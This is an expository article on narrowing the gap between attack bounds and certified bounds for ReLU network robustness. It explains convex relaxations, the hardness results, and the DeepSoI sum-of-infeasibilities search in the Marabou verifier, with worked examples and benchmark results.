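# Tightening adversarial attack bounds by searching convex relaxations of neural networks

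## Attack bounds, certified bounds and convex relaxations

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but changes a neural network's decision. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a handwritten 2 may label it a 7 after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. The size of the smallest change that alters the decision is a natural measure of robustness at that input, but nobody can compute it exactly for all but small networks, so researchers bound it from above and below. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and the size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the smallest one. A verifier proves that no adversarial example lies within a certain distance of the input, which gives a lower bound.

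There is usually a gap between the two bounds, which better proofs narrow from below and better attacks narrow from above. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, narrowed it from above using a convex relaxation, a simplified model of the network that verifiers use in proofs. They searched the relaxation for adversarial examples with smaller perturbations than those AutoAttack, a leading automated attack, had already found.

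### Three radii around an input

Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

Let x be an input that the network classifies correctly. The margin f(x′) at a nearby input x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The input x′ is adversarial when f(x′) ≤ 0, which includes ties. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness in essentially this way, as a positive minimum of the margin over the allowed inputs. The same approach covers more general properties.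 *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that adding a few layers reduces any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs to checking the sign of a single number.

"Nearby" is defined by a norm, most commonly in this literature the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The inputs within l∞ distance ε of x form a box, called the l∞ ball of radius ε, in which each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained a digit classifier with provably less than 5.8% test error at ε = 0.1, a guarantee that covers attacks changing every pixel at once by up to 0.1 each.

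The minimum adversarial perturbation is then

ε* = min ‖x′ − x‖∞ over all x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0.

An attack that succeeds returns a concrete x′. Anyone can run the network on it, confirm that f(x′) ≤ 0, and measure its distance from x. That distance is the attack bound ε_A, and it cannot be smaller than ε* because ε* is the smallest distance at which any adversarial example exists. The certified bound ε_C is a radius within which a verifier has proved that f stays positive. It cannot exceed ε*, since the proof would then cover an input at which f is not positive. Hence

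ε_C ≤ ε* ≤ ε_A.

For example, a network can have one input x, with clean value x = 0, two identical hidden units h1 = h2 = ReLU(x), and the margin f = 1 − 3h1 + 2h2. Because the two units are always equal, the margin simplifies to 1 − ReLU(x). It equals 1 at the clean input and for every negative x, then falls steadily for positive x and reaches 0 at x = 1, so ε* = 1. The weights −3 and +2 partly cancel, so one hidden unit with weight −1 would compute the same function, but training does not particularly discourage this redundancy.

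For a real network only ε_A and ε_C are available, and their ratio is the visible gap. It factors through the unknown quantity in the middle:

ε_A/ε_C = (ε_A/ε*) · (ε*/ε_C).

The ratio ε_A/ε* is the attack excess, which equals 1 when the attack has found the smallest adversarial example. The ratio ε*/ε_C is the certificate shortfall, which equals 1 when the certified bound equals ε*. A visible gap ε_A/ε_C of 4 could come from an optimal attack and a certified bound four times too small, from an exact certificate and an attack bound four times too large, or from a factor of 2 on each side. These cases call for different remedies, and the user of the network is much safer in one than in another. Salman and colleagues found attack bounds 1.5 to 5 times as large as certified bounds, but we cannot work out the two factors from that ratio alone.

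### What a failed attack leaves open

Most attacks follow the gradient of the margin. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in Salman and colleagues' comparison, starts at a point in the ball, steps in a direction that lowers f, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. On the one-input network the gradient is −1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, so an attack that starts at x = −0.3 does not move. It would not move in a ball of radius 5 either, even though most of the positive half of that ball is adversarial.

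Restarting from random points quickly fixes this failure. A uniformly random start lands on the positive side half the time, so ten starts all miss it with probability 1 in 1,024. No such calculation is available for a function with thousands of inputs and many bends. Bunel and colleagues give the general reason, which is that gradient descent gives no way to tell whether the point where it stops is a global minimum. Verification has to prove that no counterexample exists, which is a much stronger claim than that a search found none.

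Practitioners have often overlooked the difference. Wong and Kolter describe a series of defences that withstood existing attacks but failed against later ones. These included several defences from one machine learning conference, which other researchers broke before the papers had finished review. Anyone can check a successful attack with one pass through the network, but a failed attack is mostly evidence about the strength of the attack rather than the robustness of the network.

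### The cost of an exact answer

One could try to close the gap by computing ε* exactly. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard method, which is bisection. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds an adversarial example within a given radius or proves that there is none, and each result halves the interval that contains ε*. Starting from the interval between 2/3 and 1.3, six results would locate ε* to within 0.01, but each one can take a lot of computation.

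In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that the yes-or-no question is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired gaps in the proof, and the repaired version shows what makes the problem hard.

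Katz and colleagues had proposed the adversarial input itself as evidence that a "yes" is quick to check. But an input consists of real numbers, and their argument did not limit how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which labels each ReLU as active or inactive. For a ReLU with input z and output h, "active" means z ≥ 0 and h = z, and "inactive" means z ≤ 0 and h = 0. These conditions are linear, so fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hard part is therefore searching over patterns, so the problem is tractable for any network with a bounded number of ReLUs.

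For the other half of the proof Sälzer and Lange translate 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network with one hidden layer. A 3SAT instance is a list of m clauses with three terms each, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to its n variables makes at least one term in every clause true. Each variable becomes an input x_i between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = Σ_i [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j),

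where s_j adds up the terms of clause j, counting x_i for a plain variable and 1 − x_i for a negated one. Each square bracket equals the distance of x_i from ½, so the sum over i reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or exactly 1. At such inputs the sum over j is zero only if every clause contains a true term. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs spell out a satisfying assignment.

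This is a robustness question. The allowed inputs form an l∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. With n/2 − y as the margin, the centre is safe because y = 0 there, and the formula has a solution if and only if ε* ≤ ½.

The problem remains hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness using only three values for the weights and constants (one positive, one negative and zero), and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the result to ReLU networks four neurons wide, even with a fixed tolerance on the output. Proving robustness means showing that no adversarial example exists, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several l∞ robustness problems are correspondingly co-NP-complete.

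The one-input network has two ReLUs, so it has four activation patterns. When both ReLUs are active, x lies between 0 and ε and the lowest margin is 1 − ε. The margin is 1 when both are inactive, and also in the mixed patterns, which are possible only at x = 0. Solving four small linear programs is therefore enough to find the minimum margin. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Solvers skip most of them, but according to Weng and colleagues, they still take a few hours per input point on a network of that size with only five input and five output units.

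Even approximating the minimum perturbation is hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the minimum perturbation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For ten thousand neurons, ln n is about 9. The same limit applies to attacks, because if an attack always found a perturbation at most α times the minimum, dividing its size by α would give a lower bound within a factor of α. The theorem concerns worst-case networks and the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. Approximation may be much easier for trained networks, but this has to be tested empirically.

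### The triangle relaxation

Fast verifiers analyze a larger, simpler set instead of the exact network. For a ReLU with input z and output h, let l and u be lower and upper bounds on z over the whole ball. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Neither case needs approximation. The remaining case is l < 0 < u, where the graph is flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u).

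That bent line is not convex, since the straight segment between its two ends lies above it. The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and each side of the triangle gives one inequality:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper side is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced these constraints in a solver named Planet, so the triangle relaxation is also called the Planet relaxation. Salman and colleagues point out that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. The triangle has area ½·|l|·u, so it shrinks quickly as the bounds on z come closer together.

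The same triangle can be derived from the exact formulation, which is a mixed-integer program (MIP). A MIP is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues give each undecided ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Setting δ = 0 forces h = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces h = z. The relaxation drops the requirement of a definite activation pattern by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the last two constraints then gives the upper side of the triangle.

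Interval arithmetic is the least computationally demanding way to obtain the bounds l and u. It starts from the box of allowed inputs and works layer by layer, bounding each weighted sum by setting every input to whichever of its extreme values makes the sum smallest or largest. The resulting bounds are valid but often loose, because the inputs may not be able to reach those values at the same time. Ehlers tightens them by solving linear programs that minimise and maximise each neuron's value over the relaxation, then rebuilds the triangles with the new bounds and can repeat the process. This can require two linear programs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues note that practical networks may have millions of neurons. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by computing valid bounds layer by layer, using backward passes through a slightly modified copy of the network. The choice of method matters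 because loose bounds in an early layer widen the triangles in every later layer.

Given l and u, the relaxation consists of the input box, the weighted sums as equalities, and either an exact equality or a triangle for each ReLU. These constraints are all linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin f over the relaxed set. With more than two classes, Wong and Kolter solve one such program for each wrong class. Wu and colleagues instead add f ≤ 0 as a constraint and check whether the relaxed set still contains any point.

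If no point remains, the property holds, because the relaxed set contains every combination of neuron values that the real network can produce on the ball. If f is positive throughout the relaxed set, it is therefore positive for the real network too. The largest radius up to which this proof succeeds is a certified bound.

If a point does remain, its neuron values may satisfy every ReLU exactly. The point is then a real computation of the network, and its input is an adversarial example. Much more often, some h lies strictly inside its triangle and so differs from the real unit's output for that z. Such a point is a spurious solution, which violates the property only in the relaxation. On its own, it does not show whether a real adversarial example exists at that radius.

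### The relaxed bound on the one-input network

On the ball of radius ε around x = 0, both hidden units have l = −ε and u = ε, and the upper side of the triangle becomes h ≤ (x + ε)/2. The linear program treats h1 and h2 as separate quantities, each free to sit anywhere in its own triangle. To make f = 1 − 3h1 + 2h2 small it raises h1 to the upper side and lowers h2 to max(0, x). For negative x the result is 1 − 1.5(x + ε), which falls as x rises. For positive x it is 1 − 1.5ε + 0.5x, which rises with x. The minimum is at x = 0 and equals

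1 − 1.5ε.

It stays positive for every radius below 2/3, so ε_C = 2/3 and the certificate shortfall is 1.5.

At ε = 1 the optimum is x = 0, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0, with a relaxed margin of −0.5. This solution is spurious because two copies of the same unit cannot output 0.5 and 0 for the same input. The point x = 0 doesn't help an attacker either, since it is the clean input, where the real margin is 1.

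How much is lost depends on the relaxation. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, set the common ones side by side. Interval bounds keep only the range of each unit's output. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as a method named CROWN, keeps the upper side of the triangle but only one of the two lower sides. A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several units jointly. Applied to the one-input network they give:

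| Relaxation | Smallest relaxed margin | ε_C | Certificate shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | 3 |
| DeepPoly with h ≥ 0 | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | 3 |
| DeepPoly with h ≥ z | 1 − 2ε | 1/2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 1 − 1.5ε | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| Both units jointly | 1 − ε | 1 | 1 |

The joint relaxation is exact here because it retains the fact that h1 = h2. The triangle relaxation would also be exact if the margin were written with a single unit, as 1 − ReLU(x). Looseness therefore depends partly on how a network expresses a function, and Baader and colleagues study when a better expression exists. One may not exist for functions of several inputs. For example, they prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) in a form that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly on every box.

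Joint constraints do not solve the problem in general either. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that even the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer can give a lower bound arbitrarily far below the true minimum. Their proof uses the fact that the set of values a layer can produce may be non-convex. Any convex relaxation of such a set must include points the layer cannot produce, and later layers can be built to take their lowest value at those points. Splitting the input region into suitable pieces makes the bound exact. For the one-input network, a single split at x = 0 is enough, because each ReLU then stays active or stays inactive throughout each piece.

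Suppose an attack on this network starts just above 0, moves in steps of 0.65 and stops at the first success. After one step f ≈ 0.35, and on the next f crosses zero, so the attack reports ε_A = 1.3. Against the triangle bound of 2/3, the visible gap is 1.95, the product of an attack excess of 1.3 and a certificate shortfall of 1.5. The two bounds alone are not enough to determine how much of the 1.95 came from the attack.

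The relaxation at radius 1.3 includes everything the network can compute within that radius. It therefore contains every real adversarial input between 1 and 1.3 with its true neuron values, including the optimal one at x = 1. The linear program returns the spurious point x = 0, h1 = 0.65, h2 = 0, because its margin, −0.95, is lower than that of any real point. Minimising f is the right objective for a proof, but it steers the solver towards points where the relaxation is most wrong. Minimising the total ReLU violation instead, as Wu and colleagues do, might steer it towards real computations. The set that verifiers use for proofs might then also guide the search for a smaller real perturbation.

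## Minimising the sum of infeasibilities

For a chosen radius ε, Wu and colleagues' procedure, DeepSoI, adds the constraint f ≤ 0 to the triangle relaxation and searches it for a point where every ReLU constraint holds exactly. "SoI" stands for "sum of infeasibilities", a term from linear programming, where solvers often find a feasible point by minimising the total distance by which variables lie outside their bounds. In DeepSoI the variables stay inside their bounds, and the sum measures how far the ReLU outputs are from their correct values.

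### The error of one ReLU

For a ReLU with input z and output h, Wu and colleagues define the error as

E = min(h − z, h).

The first term is the error if the unit is active, when h should equal z, and the second is the error if it is inactive, when h should be 0. The smaller of the two is E = h − max(0, z), the height of the point (z, h) above the ReLU's graph. The triangle lies on or above that graph, so E is never negative there, and it is 0 only on the graph itself. The largest possible error is u|l|/(u + |l|), at z = 0 on the upper side of the triangle, so tighter bounds on z limit how much a unit can contribute to the sum.

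The sum of infeasibilities (SoI) adds up the errors of all the ReLUs:

SoI = Σ_i min(h_i − z_i, h_i).

A point of the relaxation is a real counterexample exactly when its SoI is 0. If the point is a real computation of the network, then h = max(0, z) at every ReLU, so every error is 0 and so is their sum.

Conversely, suppose the sum is 0. No error is negative, so each must be 0, and every ReLU outputs max(0, z). The relaxation imposes the input box, the weighted sums and f ≤ 0 exactly, so the point could differ from the network only at the ReLUs. The point's neuron values are therefore the ones the network computes on the input x, and x is an adversarial example within the ball.

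The proof uses both lower sides of the triangle, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. A relaxation that kept only h ≥ 0 would allow a unit with z = 0.5 and h = 0.2, whose error of −0.3 could cancel an error of 0.3 at another unit in the sum. The theorem therefore applies to the triangle relaxation and anything tighter, but not to DeepPoly, which keeps only one of the two lower sides.

### From a concave sum to linear programs

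Each error is the minimum of two linear functions, so it is concave and piecewise linear, with a graph made of flat pieces that bends only downwards. The SoI is a sum of these errors, so it is also concave and piecewise linear, which makes it hard to minimise with a linear-programming solver. A convex piecewise-linear function is easy to minimise because any local minimum is also global, but a concave one can have separate local minima at many corners of the feasible set. A method that only moves downhill may therefore stop at a corner that isn't the global minimum.

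DeepSoI avoids the difficulty by choosing one of the two terms for each ReLU in advance. The choice is a pattern p that labels each unit active (term h − z) or inactive (term h). With the pattern fixed, the objective is a sum of linear terms, and a linear program finds its smallest value over the relaxation, the cost c(p). At any given point the SoI equals the smallest of the 2ⁿ sums that n ReLUs allow. The order of two minimisations does not matter, so

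min SoI = min over all patterns p of c(p).

A pattern with cost 0 therefore leads to a point with SoI 0, which is a real counterexample.

An exact method could instead impose the pattern as a set of constraints, as in the proof by Sälzer and Lange. The linear program would then return either a counterexample or just "infeasible", and nearly all patterns are infeasible. DeepSoI puts the pattern into the objective and leaves the constraints unchanged. If the relaxation is nonempty, the objective has a finite minimum for every pattern, so a search can compare two failed patterns and continue from the one with the lower minimum.

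### A random walk over patterns

There are still 2ⁿ patterns, so DeepSoI samples them with a random walk:

1. Solve the relaxation together with f ≤ 0. If no point exists, the property holds. If the solver's point happens to satisfy every ReLU, it is a counterexample. In either case the procedure stops.
2. Otherwise, take the initial pattern from that point, labelling a ReLU active if z ≥ 0 and inactive if z < 0. Solve the linear program for its cost.
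3. Choose one ReLU at random, flip its label, and solve for the new cost c(p′).
4. Move to the new pattern with probability min(1, exp(−β[c(p′) − c(p)])). Otherwise keep the old pattern and count one rejection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost is 0, the walk has tried every pattern, or the number of rejections reaches a threshold T.

The loop can end in three ways. If the cost reaches 0, the answer is "satisfiable", and the solver's point contains the adversarial input. If the walk has tried all the patterns and none costs 0, the answer is "unsatisfiable", and no adversarial example exists within ε. If the walk reaches its limit on rejections first, the answer is "unknown".

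Step 4 is the Metropolis rule, a standard part of Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which sample from a distribution by a random walk. Here the distribution gives pattern p a probability proportional to exp(−βc(p)), so a long walk spends more time at lower-cost patterns. The rule always accepts a flip that lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged, and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets the walk leave a local minimum. Wu and colleagues use β = 10 and T = 2. With this β, an increase of 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance and an increase of 0.5 has less than a 1% chance. With these values the walk is close to a plain descent, and it ends quickly once the cost stops falling.

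Each flip requires solving a new linear program, but only the objective changes. The previous solution still satisfies all the constraints, so the solver can start from it.

Wu and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps grows, the probability that the walk has visited any given pattern tends to 1. This holds because the number of patterns is finite, flipping labels one at a time can turn any pattern into any other, and each flip has a positive chance of being proposed and accepted. So if the ball contains an adversarial example, a walk with no step limit finds one with probability 1.

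The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Leaving a local minimum whose neighbours all have an SoI higher by 1 takes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, proposals on average, and a network may have a great many such minima. A walk that accepted every flip would also reach every pattern eventually, so evidence that the SoI guides the search well has to come from experiments rather than the theorem. The theorem also does not describe the procedure as Wu and colleagues run it, since they end the walk after two rejections.

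### The search on the one-input network

In the one-input network from the previous section, both hidden units have input z = x, the margin is f = 1 − 3h1 + 2h2, and ε* = 1. The constraint f ≤ 0 requires h1 ≥ (1 + 2h2)/3, and so h1 ≥ 1/3.

Suppose ε = 1 and the solver's first point is x = −0.1, h1 = 0.45, h2 = 0. This point lies in the relaxation because the upper side of the triangle allows h1 up to (−0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.45. Its relaxed margin is −0.35. The first unit should output 0, so its error is 0.45, and the second unit's error is 0.

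Since x is negative, the initial pattern labels both units inactive, and the objective is h1 + h2. The linear program's solution has h2 = 0 and h1 = 1/3, the smallest value the margin constraint then allows. Any x from −1/3 to 0 attains this minimum, so small changes to x do not affect it.

Suppose the walk first flips the first unit. The objective becomes (h1 − x) + h2, and its minimum is still 1/3, now reached only at x = 0. Since the minimum has not changed, the walk accepts the flip. It then flips the second unit, which makes the objective (h1 − x) + (h2 − x). For positive x, this is smallest when h2 = x and h1 = (1 + 2x)/3, which gives a total of (1 − x)/3. The total falls as x grows and reaches 0 at the optimal adversarial example, x = 1, where h1 = h2 = 1.

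The walk could also have flipped the first unit back, since that flip leaves the cost unchanged too. It needs four proposals on average, none of which can be rejected. DeepSoI gets past the flat region that traps gradient descent because flipping labels changes the objective, which has a slope in x when both units are active.

The same calculation at ε = 0.8 gives a proof instead of an attack:

| Pattern (first unit, second unit) | Cost at ε = 1 | Cost at ε = 0.8 |
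|---|---|---|
| inactive, inactive | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| active, inactive | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| inactive, active | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| active, active | 0 | 0.2 |

With both units active, the linear program again increases x, but the upper side of the smaller triangle, h1 ≤ (x + 0.8)/2, stops it at x = 0.4. The smallest of the four costs is 0.2, so no counterexample exists within radius 0.8. The relaxation alone could not prove this because its certified bound is only 2/3. For radii between 2/3 and 1, the smallest cost is 1 − ε, which reaches 0 exactly at ε*.

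Only an SoI of 0 has a definite meaning, and a positive SoI does not measure how close an input is to being adversarial. At ε = 0.8, the point with the smallest SoI has x = 0.4, where the network's real margin is 0.6, although the same ball contains x = 0.8, where the real margin is only 0.2.

### DeepSoI inside a complete search

DeepSoI cannot realistically try every activation pattern of a network with hundreds of undecided ReLUs, so on its own it almost never returns "unsatisfiable" when the relaxation is feasible. Wu and colleagues therefore place it inside a complete search, which first tightens the bounds on all neurons and then solves the relaxation. If the result is inconclusive, the search picks a ReLU, splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case, and treats each in the same way. The ordinary version solves one linear program for each subproblem and splits again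 whenever the returned point is spurious, while the new version runs DeepSoI and splits only if it returns "unknown". The search remains complete because, after finitely many splits, every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive and the relaxation is exact.

The choice of ReLU to split on strongly affects the size of the search. A good choice has a large effect on the SoI, since one of the two subproblems is then closer to a counterexample and the other closer to infeasibility. DeepSoI gives an estimate of this effect at no extra cost. Each time the walk proposes flipping a ReLU, it computes the change in cost, Δ = |c(p′) − c(p)|, and updates a running score for that unit:

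PI ← γ·PI + (1 − γ)·Δ.

The score, called the pseudo-impact, starts at 0. Wu and colleagues set γ = 0.5, so recent flips count most. The search splits on the ReLU with the highest score.

In the walk at ε = 1, flipping the first unit changed the cost by 0 and flipping the second changed it by 1/3, so their scores are 0 and 1/6. If the walk had flipped the second unit first, the scores would have been swapped. With only one or two flips per unit, the score depends as much on the order of the proposals as on the units. Wu and colleagues recognise that the heuristic is inaccurate early in the search, and use a fixed branching order for roughly the first three levels.

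At ε = 0.8, splitting either unit completes the proof because it divides the ball at x = 0. The margin is 1 for negative x and at least 0.2 for positive x.

### Results on 990 queries

Wu and colleagues built DeepSoI into Marabou, an open-source verifier, and tested it on eleven networks with 90 queries each. Three classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and three classify small colour photographs from CIFAR10. For these six, Marabou checked whether a perturbation of at most ε, with ε between 0.01 and 0.15, could change the label to a randomly chosen wrong class. Three more networks estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. The last two recognise traffic signs, and their queries concern artificial haze controlled by a single number. The networks have between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs. Each query ran on one processor thread with a limit of one hour, and Gurobi, a commercial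 solver, solved the linear programs.

| Method at each node | Branching rule | Queries solved (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear program | Split-and-conquer | 463 |
| Whole query as a MIP | Gurobi's own | 673 |
| SoI, Metropolis walk | Split-and-conquer | 711 |
| SoI, greedy walk | Pseudo-impact | 721 |
| SoI, Metropolis walk | Pseudo-impact | 730 |

Split-and-conquer is an older rule that estimates how many neuron bounds a split would tighten. The comparison between 463 and 711 is the most informative, because the two configurations share the branching rule and initial bounds and differ only in whether they minimise the SoI. Minimising the SoI added 248 solved queries, and the new branching rule added 19. The greedy walk, modelled on the Boolean satisfiability method Walksat, always moves to a neighbour with a lower objective value and takes a random step when there is none. It did nearly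 as well as the Metropolis walk, so the objective seems to matter much more than the sampling details.

The results differ widely between networks. On one of the taxiing networks, with 2,048 ReLUs, the plain search solved 2 queries, the MIP solver 40 and DeepSoI with pseudo-impact 71. On the smallest digit network the MIP solver did better, with 77 against 70. On the smaller traffic-sign network both the plain search and DeepSoI with pseudo-impact solved all 90 queries, but DeepSoI took about six times as long because it probes patterns at every node, even when a few quick splits would be enough.

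DeepSoI also solved more queries than ERAN, another complete verifier that runs on ordinary processors. ERAN solved 663 in its better configuration and was ahead when the time limit was under about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues left out verifiers that run on graphics processors because their code did not use one, so these results do not show how DeepSoI compares with the fastest tools of the time.

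The result does not depend on the random choice of target class. Wu and colleagues also ran 540 digit and photograph queries that targeted the class with the second-highest score. The plain search solved 153 of them, the MIP solver 270, and the SoI methods between 293 and 307.

An attack bound can fall only when a query is satisfiable, so satisfiable queries matter most here, and DeepSoI's advantage was largest on them. When Wu and colleagues ran their two Metropolis configurations in parallel against ERAN with two threads, the DeepSoI pair solved many more satisfiable queries, while results on unsatisfiable queries were roughly equal.

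The rejection threshold T had a similar effect. In a separate test on 360 queries with a fixed branching order, the solver solved 192 satisfiable queries at T = 1 and 207 at T = 6. The rise was uneven (199, 196, 204 and 203 in between), so a difference of a few queries may be noise. The number of unsatisfiable queries solved barely changed, from 91 to 89. On the unsatisfiable queries that every setting solved, the average number of nodes fell from 12,948 at T = 1 to 5,586 at T = 4, and the average time was lowest at T = 3. Extra linear programs can help on these queries because the simplex method derives new neuron bounds as it runs. The search keeps these bounds and uses them to discard later subproblems sooner.

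### Reluplex and PeregriNN

Two earlier verifiers were also designed to steer the linear solver towards values the network can actually compute. Reluplex, introduced by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method with repair steps. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU constraint. To repair a violation, it changes one variable to match the other. This may push a third variable out of its bounds, which then needs correcting. If one ReLU needs more than a few repairs (Katz and colleagues chose five), Reluplex splits on it.

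The repairs can work well. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a network with two hidden units outputs its input unchanged, and Reluplex finds an input with output 0.5 without splitting. But each repair fixes one ReLU without accounting for the effect on the others. Suppose Reluplex starts on the one-input network at ε = 1 from x = −0.1, h1 = 0.45, h2 = 0. One possible repair raises x to 0.45 to match h1. The second unit must then rise to 0.45, which lifts the margin above 0, and restoring the margin requires h1 = 0.633. That breaks the first ReLU again. If the procedure continues in this way, x takes the values 0.45, 0.633, 0.756, 0.837 and 0.891. Each round removes a third of the remaining distance to 1, so x never reaches 1. A split on the first unit then gives x = 1 immediately.

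Wu and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the repairs and the linear solver keep undoing each other's changes until a split breaks the cycle. The Reluplex procedure in Marabou solved 263 of their 990 queries, while DeepSoI solved 730. Reluplex solved none on three of the larger networks.

*PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) is closer to DeepSoI because it also gives the linear program an objective. It minimises the total slack, where the slack of a ReLU is h − z. This is the active term of the SoI, applied to every unit whether or not it should be active. An inactive unit with z = −2 and the correct output h = 0 has a slack of 2, so a real counterexample usually has a positive total slack, and a spurious point may have a lower one.

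The problem does not appear in the two-unit network, because both units are active at x = 1 and the slack there is 0. It appears when we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(−x), with weight 0 in the margin, which leaves the function unchanged. The total slack is then h1 + h2 + h3 − x. It equals 1 at the real counterexample x = 1, and 1/3 at the spurious point x = 0, h1 = 1/3, h2 = h3 = 0. Since 1/3 is the minimum, the solver returns the spurious point. The SoI is 0 at x = 1, because the third unit's inactive term is 0 there, and 1/3 at the spurious point.

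An imperfect objective can still help. Khedr and colleagues ran the same verifier with their penalty and with no objective in the linear program. With the penalty, it proved considerably more properties once the time limit exceeded about 1.2 seconds. They gained more by weighting the layers so that slack collects in the earliest undecided layer. PeregriNN splits next in that layer, on the unit with the most slack. Reversing the weights made the results worse.

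PeregriNN's single convex objective has the advantage that one linear program can minimise it, without a search over patterns. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the three networks that classify digits, PeregriNN solved 64, 31 and 26 queries, and DeepSoI solved 70, 31 and 35. These figures compare whole programs, so the objective may not account for all of the difference. Wu and colleagues suggest using PeregriNN's penalty to choose DeepSoI's starting point.

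### Why a candidate needs replaying

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers use floating-point numbers and treat a constraint as satisfied if its violation is below a tolerance. Wu and colleagues set this tolerance to 10⁻⁹ for linear constraints. A reported SoI of 0 is therefore 0 only to within the solver's accuracy, and later layers can amplify the small errors that remain.

Counterexamples from this kind of search are particularly sensitive to such errors. The linear program requires only f ≤ 0, so it may well return a point with f = 0. On the one-input network at ε = 1 it must do so, because x = 1 is the only adversarial input in the ball. If rounding moves the answer to x = 1 − 10⁻⁹, the margin is positive and the input is not adversarial. The deployed network also rounds, often more coarsely than the solver, so its result may differ from both the exact one and the solver's.

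The remedy is to discard the solver's neuron values and run the real network on the input it found, as for any other attack. If the decision changes, the attack bound is valid whatever errors the solver made. Otherwise, the candidate fails as an attack.

The organisers of the annual verification competition have adopted the same rule. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that some tools submitted counterexamples whose stated outputs were missing or differed from what the network computed. The organisers ignored all the stated outputs and ran the networks on the submitted inputs. A tool lost 150 points for an incorrect answer and earned 10 for a correct one.

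An answer of "unsatisfiable" cannot be checked this way because there is no input to run. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivot steps and rebuilt the solver's equations when it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result. Numerical errors therefore threaten certified bounds much more than attack bounds.

### Marabou after 2022

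Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that DeepSoI replaced Reluplex as Marabou's default procedure at each node of the search. They extended it from ReLU to every piecewise-linear function that Marabou's case-splitting search supports, including maximum, absolute value and sign. It can use either Marabou's own simplex code or Gurobi. Because the walk is random, one parallel mode runs the same query on several processors with different random seeds, and only one run needs to find a counterexample.

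Marabou came second in the 2023 competition with 594 solved instances, the most of any tool that did not use a GPU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 721 using GPU-based branch and bound, and Wu, Isac and colleagues note that the gap was widest on larger networks. Marabou entered the 2024 competition with the same version of its code, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists it with a "specialized convex optimization procedure". Kaulen and colleagues do not include it among the seven tools they list for 2025.

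More recent work on Marabou has focused on proofs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a Boolean satisfiability solver. When a set of activation choices leads to a contradiction, the program identifies the choices responsible and avoids that combination for the rest of the search. It also writes a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer in a standard format that an independent program can check. In tests, over 99% of the proofs passed, and the proof mechanism helped to locate the possible source of the one incorrect answer.

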